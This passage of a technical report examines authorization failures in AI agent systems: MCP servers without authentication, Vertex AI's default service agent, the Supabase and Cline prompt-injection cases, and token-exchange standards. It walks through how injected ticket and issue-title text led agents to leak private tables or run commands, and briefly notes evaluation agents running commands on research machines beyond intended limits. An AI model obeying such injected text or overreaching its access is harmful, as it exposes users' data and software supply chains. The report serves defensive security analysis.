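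Some of the study's classifications are questionable under the protocol's own rules. A personal Slack server that reads a token from its environment at start-up and uses it for every call follows the recommendation for stdio in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), yet it fits the study's description of an insecure server. The same code would be dangerous if a dozen users shared the server over a network.

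Other programs on the user's computer could also try to use a local server. This usually gives them little new access, because a program running under the user's account can often read the saved token itself. The exception is a program with restricted access, such as an agent that can't read the user's files but can call the server.

Binding the authorization to the caller would not protect a local server from prompt injection, because the injected request would still come from the user's own assistant.

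Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes MCP servers as generally intended to run locally or inside a trusted network, but counts 12,520 that anyone could reach on 28 April 2026. The total passed 21,000 by 6 May, although much of the increase may reflect a scan that began only on 24 April. One server, apparently on somebody's laptop, offered a full command shell and clipboard access. About 90 had tools with names like "run_command". Censys read the tool lists but did not try the tools, so some may not have worked, and at least one alarming server was probably a decoy for attackers.

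### What live servers ask for

Later studies contacted servers on the internet and recorded whether they asked for credentials.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve an application's access without giving it a password. One of Padilla's scans, in July, found that 106 of 464 servers required no credential.

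| Study | What it examined | No check or credential required |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Code of about 5,400 servers | 24% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 41% |
| Padilla, one scan | 464 live servers | 23% |

The two live studies found servers in different ways, which may explain part of the gap between their results. The set of servers also changes quickly. Three days after Padilla's scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared.

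Padilla gives much more prominence to another number, that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, and at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, which is misleading because many used keys or fixed tokens instead. The tests left out servers that rejected every probe, which are presumably among the better protected. The paper's count of 687 tools that run system commands without authentication is also doubtful. Censys had reported exactly the same number of "system control" services in April, and although the match may be a coincidence, the two studies counted different things.

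A server with no authentication isn't necessarily dangerous, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Akamai also found flaws, including missing authentication, in three popular servers for databases. The flaws in the one for Apache Pinot received the maximum severity score of 10.

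Requiring a credential does not by itself prevent caller identity confusion, because a whole team may use the same API key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared keys. The live studies don't show how many servers issue a separate key to each user, so between 41% and 70% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found may be unable to tell their callers apart.

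OAuth can identify each user, but developers often implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was that anyone could register an application with any address. After a user approves an application, OAuth sends a code to that address, and the application exchanges the code for a token. An attacker could therefore register an application with their own address, persuade a user to approve it, and receive the code. The researchers chose servers that support automatic registration and dropped those they couldn't test, so the finding doesn't mean that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed.

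### What the protocol requires

Authorization is optional in the July 2026 version of MCP, but a web server that supports it should follow rules based on OAuth. Under those rules, the client must send a token with every request and the server must check it. This would stop the contractor in the Slack example, because the contractor's agent would need its own token and could not rely on the administrator's earlier sign-in.

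The client must also specify which server it wants a token for, and Model Context Protocol requires each server to reject tokens meant for any other. Suppose the sales manager signs in to a calendar tool run by an outside company. Without this rule, the company could present her token to the salary server, which would receive a genuine token in her name. Model Context Protocol's July revision similarly bars clients from using credentials from one authorization server with another.

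The same concern explains why a server must not pass a client's token on to the service behind it, which is called token passthrough. If the salary server forwarded the manager's token to the database, the database would have to accept a token meant for the salary server. Any other program that obtained the token could also use it to query the database, which could not reliably distinguish that program's queries from the salary server's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the server to use a separate token, issued by the authorization server of the service it is calling.

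The same document also addresses a consent problem very similar to caller identity confusion. Some MCP servers connect many client applications to an outside service under a single registered ID. If a user has already approved that ID, the outside service might not ask again when an attacker's application makes a request through the same server. Model Context Protocol requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

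Under these rules, the separate token that an MCP server uses with the service behind it doesn't have to represent the user who made the request. A salary server could correctly verify the manager's token, then query the database as hr-reports and return everyone's pay. Model Context Protocol makes servers responsible for keeping data from unauthorized parties, but leaves developers to work out how. One option is token exchange, in which the server trades the user's token for a new one that identifies the same user to the next service.

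The MCP specification deserves more blame for caller identity confusion than Huang and colleagues give it. They say the confusion is not a flaw in the specification, because MCP lets servers reuse an authorization without dictating how they limit it. But developers tend to keep the defaults they are given, and Padilla compares MCP with the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which originally accepted network connections without authentication and left many systems exposed. Padilla proposes that MCP software require OAuth on web servers unless the developer turns it off, which seems right for any server that can reach private data.

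New rules also take time to reach live servers. MCP had no authentication requirements when it launched in November 2024, adopted OAuth in March 2025, and added the check on a token's intended server that June. In April 2026, 89.4% of the services that Censys found still reported the March 2025 version. (Clients and servers negotiate which version to use, so this may partly reflect what the scanner asked for.)

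The fix that Huang and colleagues propose is already outdated. They recommend creating a separate session when a client first connects, in a step called "initialize", and tying the session to that client's identity and token. Their sample code appears to recognise a client by comparing the name it gives with a name saved beside the token. A client can give any name, so a developer who copied this code literally would repeat OpenClaw's mistake. The July revision removed both the initialize step and sessions. Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out that a server that relied on the connection to keep track of its caller now needs another method.

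Akamai says the revision ends the hijacking of protocol sessions but leaves developers to build the security boundaries themselves. A server can still keep one Slack token in memory and use it for every caller, because that token was never part of the protocol's session.

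## Google Vertex AI: agents that inherit the platform's service account

The Slack server in the last section had broad access because an administrator had signed in to it. An agent on Google's cloud can have such access without anyone signing in or choosing an account for it. Vertex AI was Google's platform for building and running AI systems until Google folded it into a larger product, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. If a customer deploys an agent there without specifying an account, Google attaches one that it manages. In 2026 two security teams showed that this arrangement could give people data that their own accounts couldn't open.

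### How a deployed agent gets its identity

Google Cloud customers keep their files, databases and programs in projects, and control who can do what in each one. A deployed agent is a program running on Google's machines. It needs an identity because it has to call a language model, write logs and save conversations, sometimes when no user is signed in.

Agents on Vertex AI run by default as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. A service agent is a service account that Google creates so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project. Nobody has to store a password for the account, because code on the agent's machine can get an access token from an internal address, the metadata service, and then act as the account. This is safer than a long-lived key that a developer might leave in a configuration file. But any code on the machine can get the token, including code added later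 for another purpose.

Developers write an agent's tools as ordinary Python code, so anyone who can update the agent can change what runs on its machine. That person's own account may have no access to the company's files, but Google's storage service never checks that account because the request comes from the service agent, which does have access.

The service agent is also easy to overlook because Google's page for managing access leaves out such accounts until an administrator ticks a box to include them. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, Google grants the account's role on the project, so its permissions aren't limited to one agent's files. Every agent in the project that keeps the default shares the account, so if an administrator gives the account an extra role for one agent, the others gain that role too.

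### XM Cyber's two routes

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, describe two ways to take over a service agent. They work for the security company XM Cyber.

One attack starts with permission to update an existing agent. Shparaga and Hasson put their own code in a currency-conversion tool. When someone used the tool, the code gave them control of the agent's machine, and they obtained a token for the service agent. Updating an agent normally involves uploading the new code to a storage area, but they found that a public storage area in any account also worked, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's project.

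The service agent could read every chat session, the agents' saved memories and the files in the project's storage buckets. Shparaga and Hasson emphasise reading, but the account had every permission over memories, so an attacker could presumably also change or delete them.

The other route involves Ray, a library for spreading AI work over many machines, which Vertex AI can run for a customer. The attacker needed only the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant for read-only access. Google's web console showed viewers a link to a command shell on the main machine of a project's Ray cluster, where they had full administrator control. From there they could get a token for a different account, the Custom Code Service Agent.

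That account's role includes permission to issue tokens for other service accounts. The token the researchers extracted couldn't do this because its scopes limited which Google services it worked with. It could still read and write storage buckets, logs and data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so a person with a read-only role could change the company's data.

Shparaga and Hasson call both routes confused deputy attacks. Both fit the formal definition given earlier, since the service agent can access the files and the person cannot. But Hardy's customer only gave a file name to an uncompromised compiler, whereas these attackers rewrote the agent or took over its machine. Vertex AI itself is a better candidate for the deputy, because it runs code for a user with few rights and lets that code use a powerful account.

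Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether to fix anything. This position is fairly reasonable for the agent route. Someone who can change a program can generally do whatever the program can do, so a company could treat the right to update agents as a right to read the project's files, but it would have to know that one brings the other. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that permission to create an agent implies read access to the project's stored files, but doesn't mention permission to update one, which was all that Shparaga and Hasson used.

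Google's position is much harder to defend for Ray. Google warns on the same page that people who can create custom training jobs effectively have editor-level access to storage and BigQuery, but a viewer could reach the Custom Code Service Agent without permission to create those jobs. An administrator who assigns a role called "Viewer" has no reason to expect it to include control of a machine.

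### What Unit 42 reached with the same account

*Double Agents* describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team deployed its own agent in a test project and gave it a tool that returned the service agent's credentials to whoever called the deployed agent. The team therefore started with permission to deploy an agent.

An outsider wouldn't necessarily need permission to deploy agents, or even an account in the project. Unit 42 warns that attackers can publish ready-made agents that contain harmful code. An employee who has permission to deploy agents might install one because it looks useful.

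The credentials gave Unit 42 read access to all the data in the customer's storage buckets, through the same four storage permissions that XM Cyber had listed. They also worked on some of Google's own systems, where Unit 42 downloaded private software images that form the core of Google's agent service and could list other images it hadn't known about. Ordinary customer accounts couldn't open the images it downloaded. In the Google-managed project that hosted the agent, Unit 42 found deployment files that named further internal storage areas, but it was denied access when it tried to open one of them.

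Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevent the service agent from altering production images. If so, someone who stole this account's credentials could study Google's software but couldn't use them to plant code in other customers' agents.

The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. Reading someone's email would also require a permission that the account didn't have by default, so Unit 42 treats the scopes as a latent risk. In the Ray case, a narrow scope limited the damage from an overly powerful role, but these scopes wouldn't limit the damage if somebody later gave the account access to company email.

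### Google's changes and the current default

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also changed the process for deploying agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google mainly advised customers to use their own service account and give it only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google removed any permissions from the default account.

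The default account still has broad permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents use the Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the customer chooses otherwise, and Google Cloud still lists all four storage permissions for it. The account can also create and delete the endpoints through which models receive requests, and fetch tokens for reading the customer's linked code repositories.

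Google now recommends a third option, called agent identity, which gives each agent its own account. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended it for test environments only.

| | Default service agent | Custom service account | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Every agent that keeps the default | The agents the customer assigns to it | One agent |
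| Stored files it can read at first | All files in the project | Whatever the customer allows | None |
| Conversations and memories | Those of all agents in the project | Depends on the roles the customer grants | Its own |

According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, Google also ties the token to a certificate on the agent's machine. This would stop an attacker from using a copied token on another machine, but code running on the agent's machine could presumably still use the token. The smaller set of permissions therefore matters more.

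A recommendation helps only the developers who follow it, and Padilla's point about MCP, that many will keep the default, applies here too. Google may be reluctant to change the default because existing agents that read stored files would stop working. It could avoid that by making agent identity the default for new agents only, as ServiceNow did with its stricter rule about who may start an agent.

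### A coding assistant with a key to every row

A developer can create the same problem by giving an agent a powerful key. The best-known example involves Supabase, which provides databases for apps.

Supabase customers can protect their data with row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. For example, a rule might limit customers to their own support tickets, so that even if a customer's app requests every ticket, the database returns only that customer's. A similar rule could enforce the eight-row limit on the salary table if the database received the sales manager's identity with the request.

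Some programs, such as one that calculates all customers' bills overnight, need every row and don't act for any particular user. For these programs, Supabase has a database role called "service_role", which is exempt from row-level security and meant for trusted code on a company's own servers. A program that connects with this role has ambient authority over all the rows, whoever asked it to act.

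In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a coding assistant that used this role. In Willison's (2025) account, an attacker with an ordinary customer account files a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. A developer then asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The assistant, which reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, follows the instructions, reads a private table and copies its contents into the ticket. The attacker can then read the data there, because row-level security lets customers read their own tickets.

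AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow also began with a ticket, but the ServiceNow agent had only the permissions of the administrator using it. The Supabase assistant's access didn't depend on the developer's permissions.

Willison had warned a few weeks earlier about agents that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. People often combine these abilities by connecting several tools, but in the Supabase case a single MCP server provided all three.

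### Supabase's response

In a July 2025 discussion on Hacker News, Supabase promised more warnings, better detection of prompt injection, and tokens with finer permissions. It also complained that General Analysis had ignored its disclosure process and its messages.

In a fuller reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase said it had received no reports of a customer losing data this way. It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it called "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. Both statements can be true, because the database was enforcing rules that exempt service_role. Those rules would therefore not keep a customer's table private from a server running under that role.

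Supabase was more candid about its attempts to protect the model. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with software that detects dangerous text. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have blocked the demonstrated attack because the assistant had to write the stolen data into a ticket. But Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, and an assistant with another tool, such as email, could still send the data out. Supabase recommends that people manually approve each tool call, although it expects them to get tired of this.

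Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of real users, and to use a separate test database or anonymised records instead. This is good advice because an assistant can't leak records it has no access to. But Supabase admits in the same article that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their live database. Its plans at the time included two features that might help them more: tokens limited to particular tools and data, and an MCP server that applies the customer's existing row-level rules.

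### Why the logs look normal

Google's storage service received a valid token from an account that was allowed to read the files, and Supabase's database received queries from a role that was allowed to read every row. No login failed and no request was refused in either case, so a log of the theft would contain the same kinds of entries as a log of ordinary work.

An investigator could still look for unusual behaviour. For example, an agent that converts currencies has no obvious reason to open every storage bucket in a project. But when several agents share the default account, the account name in a log doesn't show which agent opened the buckets, and behaviour that is odd for one agent may be normal for another.

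Giving an agent its own identity helps with this. Google Cloud says the logs then show both the agent and the user when the agent acts for a user, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. In May 2026, Google also added a user ID to the logs of customers who choose to record prompts and responses, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Neither record shows who wrote the text the agent has read. In the Supabase example, a log that named the developer would be accurate, since the developer did ask for the tickets, but it would direct suspicion at the wrong person.

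### What a narrower account changes, and what it costs

Suppose the company from the salary example runs an agent on Google's platform to summarise job applications. The applications are in one storage bucket, and the same project has other buckets for payroll files and job descriptions. The agent has a tool that opens a stored file by name. One application contains text that leads the agent to open a payroll file.

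| Action | Default service agent | Agent identity with access to the applications bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an application | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open a payroll file because of injected text | Allowed | Refused |
| Open another candidate's application because of injected text | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compare an application with the job description | Allowed | Refused until someone grants access |

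The narrower account protects the payroll files even if the model follows the injected instruction. It doesn't protect the other applications, because the agent needs access to the bucket that holds them. The company could reduce this risk by having its own software choose the file, so that the agent receives one application at a time.

In the last row, the agent loses a harmless and useful function. It can't make the comparison with the job description until somebody notices the refusal, works out the cause and adds a permission. This can be difficult. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer oumaima couldn't tell which account their deployed agent was running as, and the reply was to contact Google's support staff. Google's software can now report the account an agent uses, which should make such problems easier to solve.

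Setting up an agent identity is fairly simple. The developer selects it when deploying the agent, then grants it access to the bucket. A custom service account takes more work. According to Google Cloud, the customer must:

1. create the account
2. give it a role for using the platform, along with any other roles the agent's code needs
3. give the developer permission to use the account
4. name the account when deploying the agent.

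If the account belongs to a different project, an administrator must also make sure that no company policy blocks its use across projects, and let Google's platform create tokens for it.

The developer's permission in step 3 is worth setting up because it adds a check that the default lacks. With it, a company can let someone deploy agents without letting them use the account that reads payroll files. Google requires this permission for deploying an agent, but doesn't say in its instructions whether updating an existing one requires it too. XM Cyber's route was to update an existing agent, so a company should test whether updates require the permission before relying on it.

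A custom service account can also have more access than it needs. Google Cloud warns that its ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends creating custom roles. That takes more work, and a developer with a deadline may be tempted to grant a broad role.

To reduce the effort, Google Cloud suggests that an administrator grant routine permissions, such as writing logs and calling models, to all agents in a project at once, and then grant access to sensitive data one agent at a time. The job-application agent would then need only one permission of its own to start work, read access to the applications bucket.

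## Cline: a public request that reached a trusted release pipeline

A narrow account limits what an agent can do directly, but not what other software does with the files the agent leaves behind. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installs. In December 2025 its developers set up an agent to sort bug reports from the public, without giving it the credentials they used to publish releases. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, very probably by a route that began with a bug report the agent read.

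### From a bug report to a release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). GitHub runs workflows, which are automated steps triggered by events such as a new issue. For each new issue, Cline's triage workflow started Anthropic's Claude with the ability to run shell commands and put the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions.

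In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that a stranger could use the issue title to make Claude run commands of their choosing. He tested this on a copy of Cline's project, and it worked every time.

These commands could do little harm by themselves. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the triage workflow could read the project's code and write to issues, but couldn't change the code. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that built Cline's nightly test release. A cache stores files from earlier runs so that later runs don't have to download them again. The nightly workflow ran software from this cache, so anyone who controlled the triage workflow could leave altered files there. When the nightly workflow ran those files, they had access to the publishing credentials.

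| Stage | Who could start it | What it could use | What the next stage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage workflow | Anyone with a GitHub account | A shell, the issues and the shared cache | Cached files, because they came from the same project |
| Nightly release workflow | A timer | The shared cache and the publishing credentials | A valid publishing token, whoever sent it |
| npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages | Anyone with a valid token | Cline's package listing | A new version, because it appeared under Cline's name |

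Checking who started the nightly workflow wouldn't have helped, because a timer started it, as the developers intended. Khan points out that the workflow's credentials could publish Cline's main release as well as the nightly one, because npm ties a token to a package and Cline used one package for both. The two stores that carry Cline's extension for code editors tie tokens to the publisher, so those tokens could also publish either release.

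### How certain the route is

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own "github-actions" had opened it on 28 January with an injected instruction in the title. Khan didn't publish his findings until 9 February, but his test copy had been public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there.

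Khan also saw signs of tampered cache files in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says he can't be sure the attacker used it. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* presents the whole sequence as established. Nobody has published a record of the token being stolen, or shown that the person who opened the issue also published the release. Still, the dates fit together well, and nobody has proposed another explanation.

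Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no answer to that report or to his later messages. When he went public, Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The page it used to check its work showed no active tokens, because that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they still had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. It discovered its mistake only after somebody used the token on 17 February. (grith dates the discovery to 11 February, which conflicts with the correction that Cline sent Khan.)

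### What the 4,000 figure counts

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change from the previous release was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the personal assistant with the name-matching flaws described earlier. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. grith counts these as 4,000 compromised machines, but one machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems download packages too.

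The figure is about what ordinary traffic would produce. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of Cline over the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to install anything, since people were already installing Cline.

Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker a lasting foothold, because it can run permanently in the background with access to files and passwords. Plate found that this installation didn't set up or start the background program, and thought the attack was more like a prank. Plate's assessment fits the known harm better. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords, and it would have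 reached the same people.

### Who may start the agent

Cline ran its agent with Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for using Claude in GitHub workflows. By default, only people with write access to a project, meaning permission to change its code, can start Claude this way. Cline changed a setting so that anyone could start the agent. It had an obvious reason, since most people who report bugs don't have write access and the agent would otherwise have ignored them.

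In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) found the same setting in Anthropic's own example triage workflow. Anthropic's documentation called the setting a significant security risk and reserved it for workflows with extremely limited permissions. Judged only by its GitHub permissions, Cline's workflow nearly met this condition. It was dangerous because it also had access to a shell and a shared cache, which a list of GitHub permissions doesn't show.

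RyotaK recommends never opening such workflows to everyone. Even permission to write to issues lets an attacker rewrite other people's issues, and the workflow also needs a secret key to use Claude. The advice may be too strict for an agent that can only choose a label from a fixed list, but it seems right for one that can run commands.

The default restriction was also flawed, because it let in any caller whose name ended in "[bot]", which marks a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues on any public project, but the developers apparently assumed that only apps trusted by a project would contact it. The check confirmed that the caller was an app, but not whose app it was. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Cline's attacker did not need the flaw, because Cline had let in all callers.

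### Why checking the caller doesn't establish the author

In the Cline case, the same stranger started the workflow and wrote the text it read, so a check for write access would have stopped that person. The same check wouldn't have been enough if someone with write access had started a workflow that read a stranger's text.

GitHub projects had this problem before they used AI agents. Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. Each update arrives as a pull request, a set of changes that somebody must accept before they become part of the code. Accepting these by hand is tedious, so some projects wrote workflows that accepted a pull request automatically if Dependabot was the caller. The workflows checked github.actor, which names whoever caused the latest event.

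Vincent (2024) showed in *GitHub Actions exploitation* that this value can name Dependabot even when someone else wrote the changes. A stranger could open a pull request containing their own code and then get Dependabot to update it. The update started the workflow again with Dependabot as the caller, and the workflow accepted the stranger's code. Vincent demonstrated this on a copy of Spring Security, a library that protects Java applications. The package manager Homebrew had a similar workflow, but it checked who had opened the pull request, and Vincent found no way to bypass this check.

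BoostSecurity Labs' *Weaponizing Dependabot* describes the bot as a confused deputy and reports that attackers used this technique against another project, Kong Ingress Controller, in December 2024. It recommends checking the pull request's author instead, but says this is "most likely" safe only when the event isn't an update to an existing pull request. Sonar and zizmor, two tools that search code for mistakes, now warn developers about checks for a trusted bot.

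AI agents widen the gap between caller and author because they read so much text. If a Cline maintainer asks Claude to investigate a stranger's bug report, the caller check passes, as it did for the administrator whose ServiceNow agent read a planted ticket.

The text can also change after the check. RyotaK describes how an attacker who could edit issues might alter a trusted person's issue after it triggered a workflow but before Claude read it. In response, Anthropic made the software ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started.

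In August 2026, Jha found a way around the time limit, described in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. When a maintainer started Claude by labeling an issue, the software checked the maintainer's permission correctly, but it looked up the starting time separately and could take it from a later event caused by someone else. A collaborator without write access could therefore add a comment after the maintainer had approved the work, and Claude would treat the comment as part of that approval.

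Jha's test is especially useful because the added comment contained no instruction. The maintainer had asked Claude to copy a value from the discussion into a file. The comment supplied a false value, which Claude copied and saved to the project, as asked. A model that never obeyed injected instructions would presumably have done the same. When Jha tied the starting time to the maintainer's own event, the false value stayed out of the file. Anthropic had confirmed the flaw, but Jha knew of no fixed version as of 24 August.

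Fixing this requires a record of the request's provenance, like the one Surapani and colleagues propose, that also shows when each part was written. The record alone doesn't determine what the agent should do, because a triage agent has to read strangers' reports. But software outside the model could use it to deny shell access to any run that includes a stranger's text.

### Two cases without an outside attacker

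Provenance is less helpful when the problem starts inside the organisation. In an incident at Meta in March 2026, an AI agent gave advice and an employee with the necessary rights carried it out. An access check would have passed because the employee had permission, and limiting the agent's own account would have made no difference because the employee used their own rights to act on the advice. Cline's nightly workflow similarly ran whatever the cache contained, although the employee, unlike the workflow, could have questioned what they received.

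In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation ran commands on the company's research computers. The agents originated the commands themselves, so searching their input for a stranger's text would have missed the problem. A company can guard against this only by limiting which computers such agents can reach, whatever the agents decide.

### What each remedy would miss

Cline already had partly separate identities for reading and releasing, which is the most natural response to this case. Its triage workflow had its own limited permissions and no publishing token. The separation failed because the triage and release workflows used the same cache. Khan recommends that Cline remove the triage agent's shell and file-writing tools, stop using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and publish nightly releases under a different name with different credentials. Any of the three would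 have made the attack on the main release much harder.

Cline stopped using caches in its publishing workflows and removed the triage workflow altogether. If it had only separated the nightly credentials, an attacker could still have sent harmful code to everyone who tests nightly versions. Separate identities also don't stop people from passing bad content across the boundary. For example, a maintainer might read the triage agent's summary of a bug, accept its suggested fix and release it.

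Approval by a named person was also partly in place. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its production releases. The attacker bypassed this by publishing the package directly to npm, which required only a valid token. Approval is effective only if the registry requires it or the publishing credential can't be used without it.

Even then, the approver has to check the finished package, because an attacker who tampers with the cache can alter what a workflow builds without changing the source code a maintainer reviews. The one-line change in the February release would have been easy to spot in the package. The Meta incident shows that a person can also approve an action, or carry it out, because an agent recommended it.

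Signed provenance is a record, signed when a package is built, of which project and workflow produced it. On npm it often comes with trusted publishing, which gives the workflow a short-lived credential for each release so that nobody has to store a token. Accounts differ on whether Cline used trusted publishing before the attack. grith says it didn't, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says Cline moved to it afterwards. But Likhith reports that all the earlier legitimate releases used it, and Plate reproduces the record of a nightly version with signed provenance. Cline had probably adopted trusted publishing for at least some releases while leaving the old token valid.

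If so, the attacker succeeded because npm accepted an unsigned release from a project that normally signed its releases. StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it was unsigned and came from a different publisher account. But the package stayed available for almost eight hours. Plate notes that developers can't realistically check signatures by hand for the hundreds or thousands of packages their software depends on, so npm and similar tools would have to do it for them.

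grith, which sells a security product for coding agents, argues that trusted publishing alone would have prevented the attack. This is true of the February release, provided that Cline had also disabled the old token. It isn't true of the route by which the attacker probably got the token. Someone who can run code inside the nightly workflow doesn't need to steal a token, because they can alter the package before the workflow publishes it. The package would then carry a valid signature saying that Cline's own workflow had built it from Cline's own project, and both statements would be correct.

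As a cruder protection, Likhith suggests waiting a couple of days before installing any new version. Developers who did this would have avoided the February release without knowing anything about tokens or caches, since Cline withdrew it the same day. But they would also get urgent security fixes a couple of days late, and the delay works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime.

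## Delegation tokens and gateways that name the user behind the agent

npm accepted a release of Cline from anyone with a valid token, much as the salary database answers any query from hr-reports. Credentials like these identify an account but not the person who wanted the request. OAuth has had a standard way to identify both since January 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues.

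### Exchanging the user's token for one that names the agent too

Suppose the sales manager's assistant can contact the salary database directly. A token exchange would work like this:

1. The manager signs in, and the assistant receives a token that represents her.
2. The assistant sends her token to the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It also sends a token of its own, and specifies which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there.
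3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether company policy lets this assistant act for this manager.
4. If so, it issues a new token for the salary database, with the manager as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
5. The assistant presents the new token to the database, which can apply the manager's rights and log both names.

The new token might contain these fields:

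```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "hr-assistant" },
  "aud": "salary-database",
  "scope": "salaries.read",
  "exp": 1796461260
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the subject, the actor, the system the token is for (its audience), the permission, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The authorization server typically signs the token, so the database can detect whether the assistant has changed "sales-manager" to "head-of-hr".

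Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token. The database would still return the manager's eight rows, but it couldn't distinguish the assistant from the manager. It would log the query as if she had run it herself, and an administrator who wanted to block a faulty assistant at the database would have to block her too.

The standard allows both kinds of token. Jones and colleagues make the actor's token optional and let the authorization server decide whether the new token names both parties. In their introductory example, a service sends only the user's token. A company that buys software with "support for token exchange" should therefore check whether the agent's name reaches the last system. The standard also lets a server skip checking who is requesting the exchange, although Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

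As with Google's logs, naming both parties doesn't reveal who wrote the text the agent has read.

### Where the standards for agents stand

Token exchange is a finished standard, but the work on applying it to AI agents still consists of drafts. The draft with the most official support is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that its security section still read "TODO Security". The July version (IETF, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Surapani and colleagues recorded in mid-August that no IETF working group had adopted the draft. By 9 September, the WIMSE group, which works on identity for running programs, had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it.

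An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025), dealt more directly with consent. It would have required users to approve a particular agent by name before the agent could get a token to act for them. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) revised the draft that August, but it expired on 26 February 2026.

Several people submitted their own drafts in 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses token exchange to narrow an agent's authority and adds no new token fields. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and chains of agents. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) is a proposed separate protocol with its own token types.

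These proposals overlap, and a company can't yet assume that its partners will choose the same one. A more basic problem, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), is that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across token types. A database that finds the agent's name in one type might miss it in another. Even OAuth 2.1, the consolidated version that MCP builds on, was still a draft in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, with its latest version dated March 2026. A company can use token exchange today among systems it controls, but it would have to agree on the details separately with each outside partner.

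### A gateway that checks who sent each message

An assistant that serves several people may hold tokens for all of them, and a message could lead it to use the wrong one. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that takes this choice away from the agent. The gateway, aiAuthZ, runs on a separate machine and approves or refuses each of the agent's tool calls. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it can't read or change the gateway's rules.

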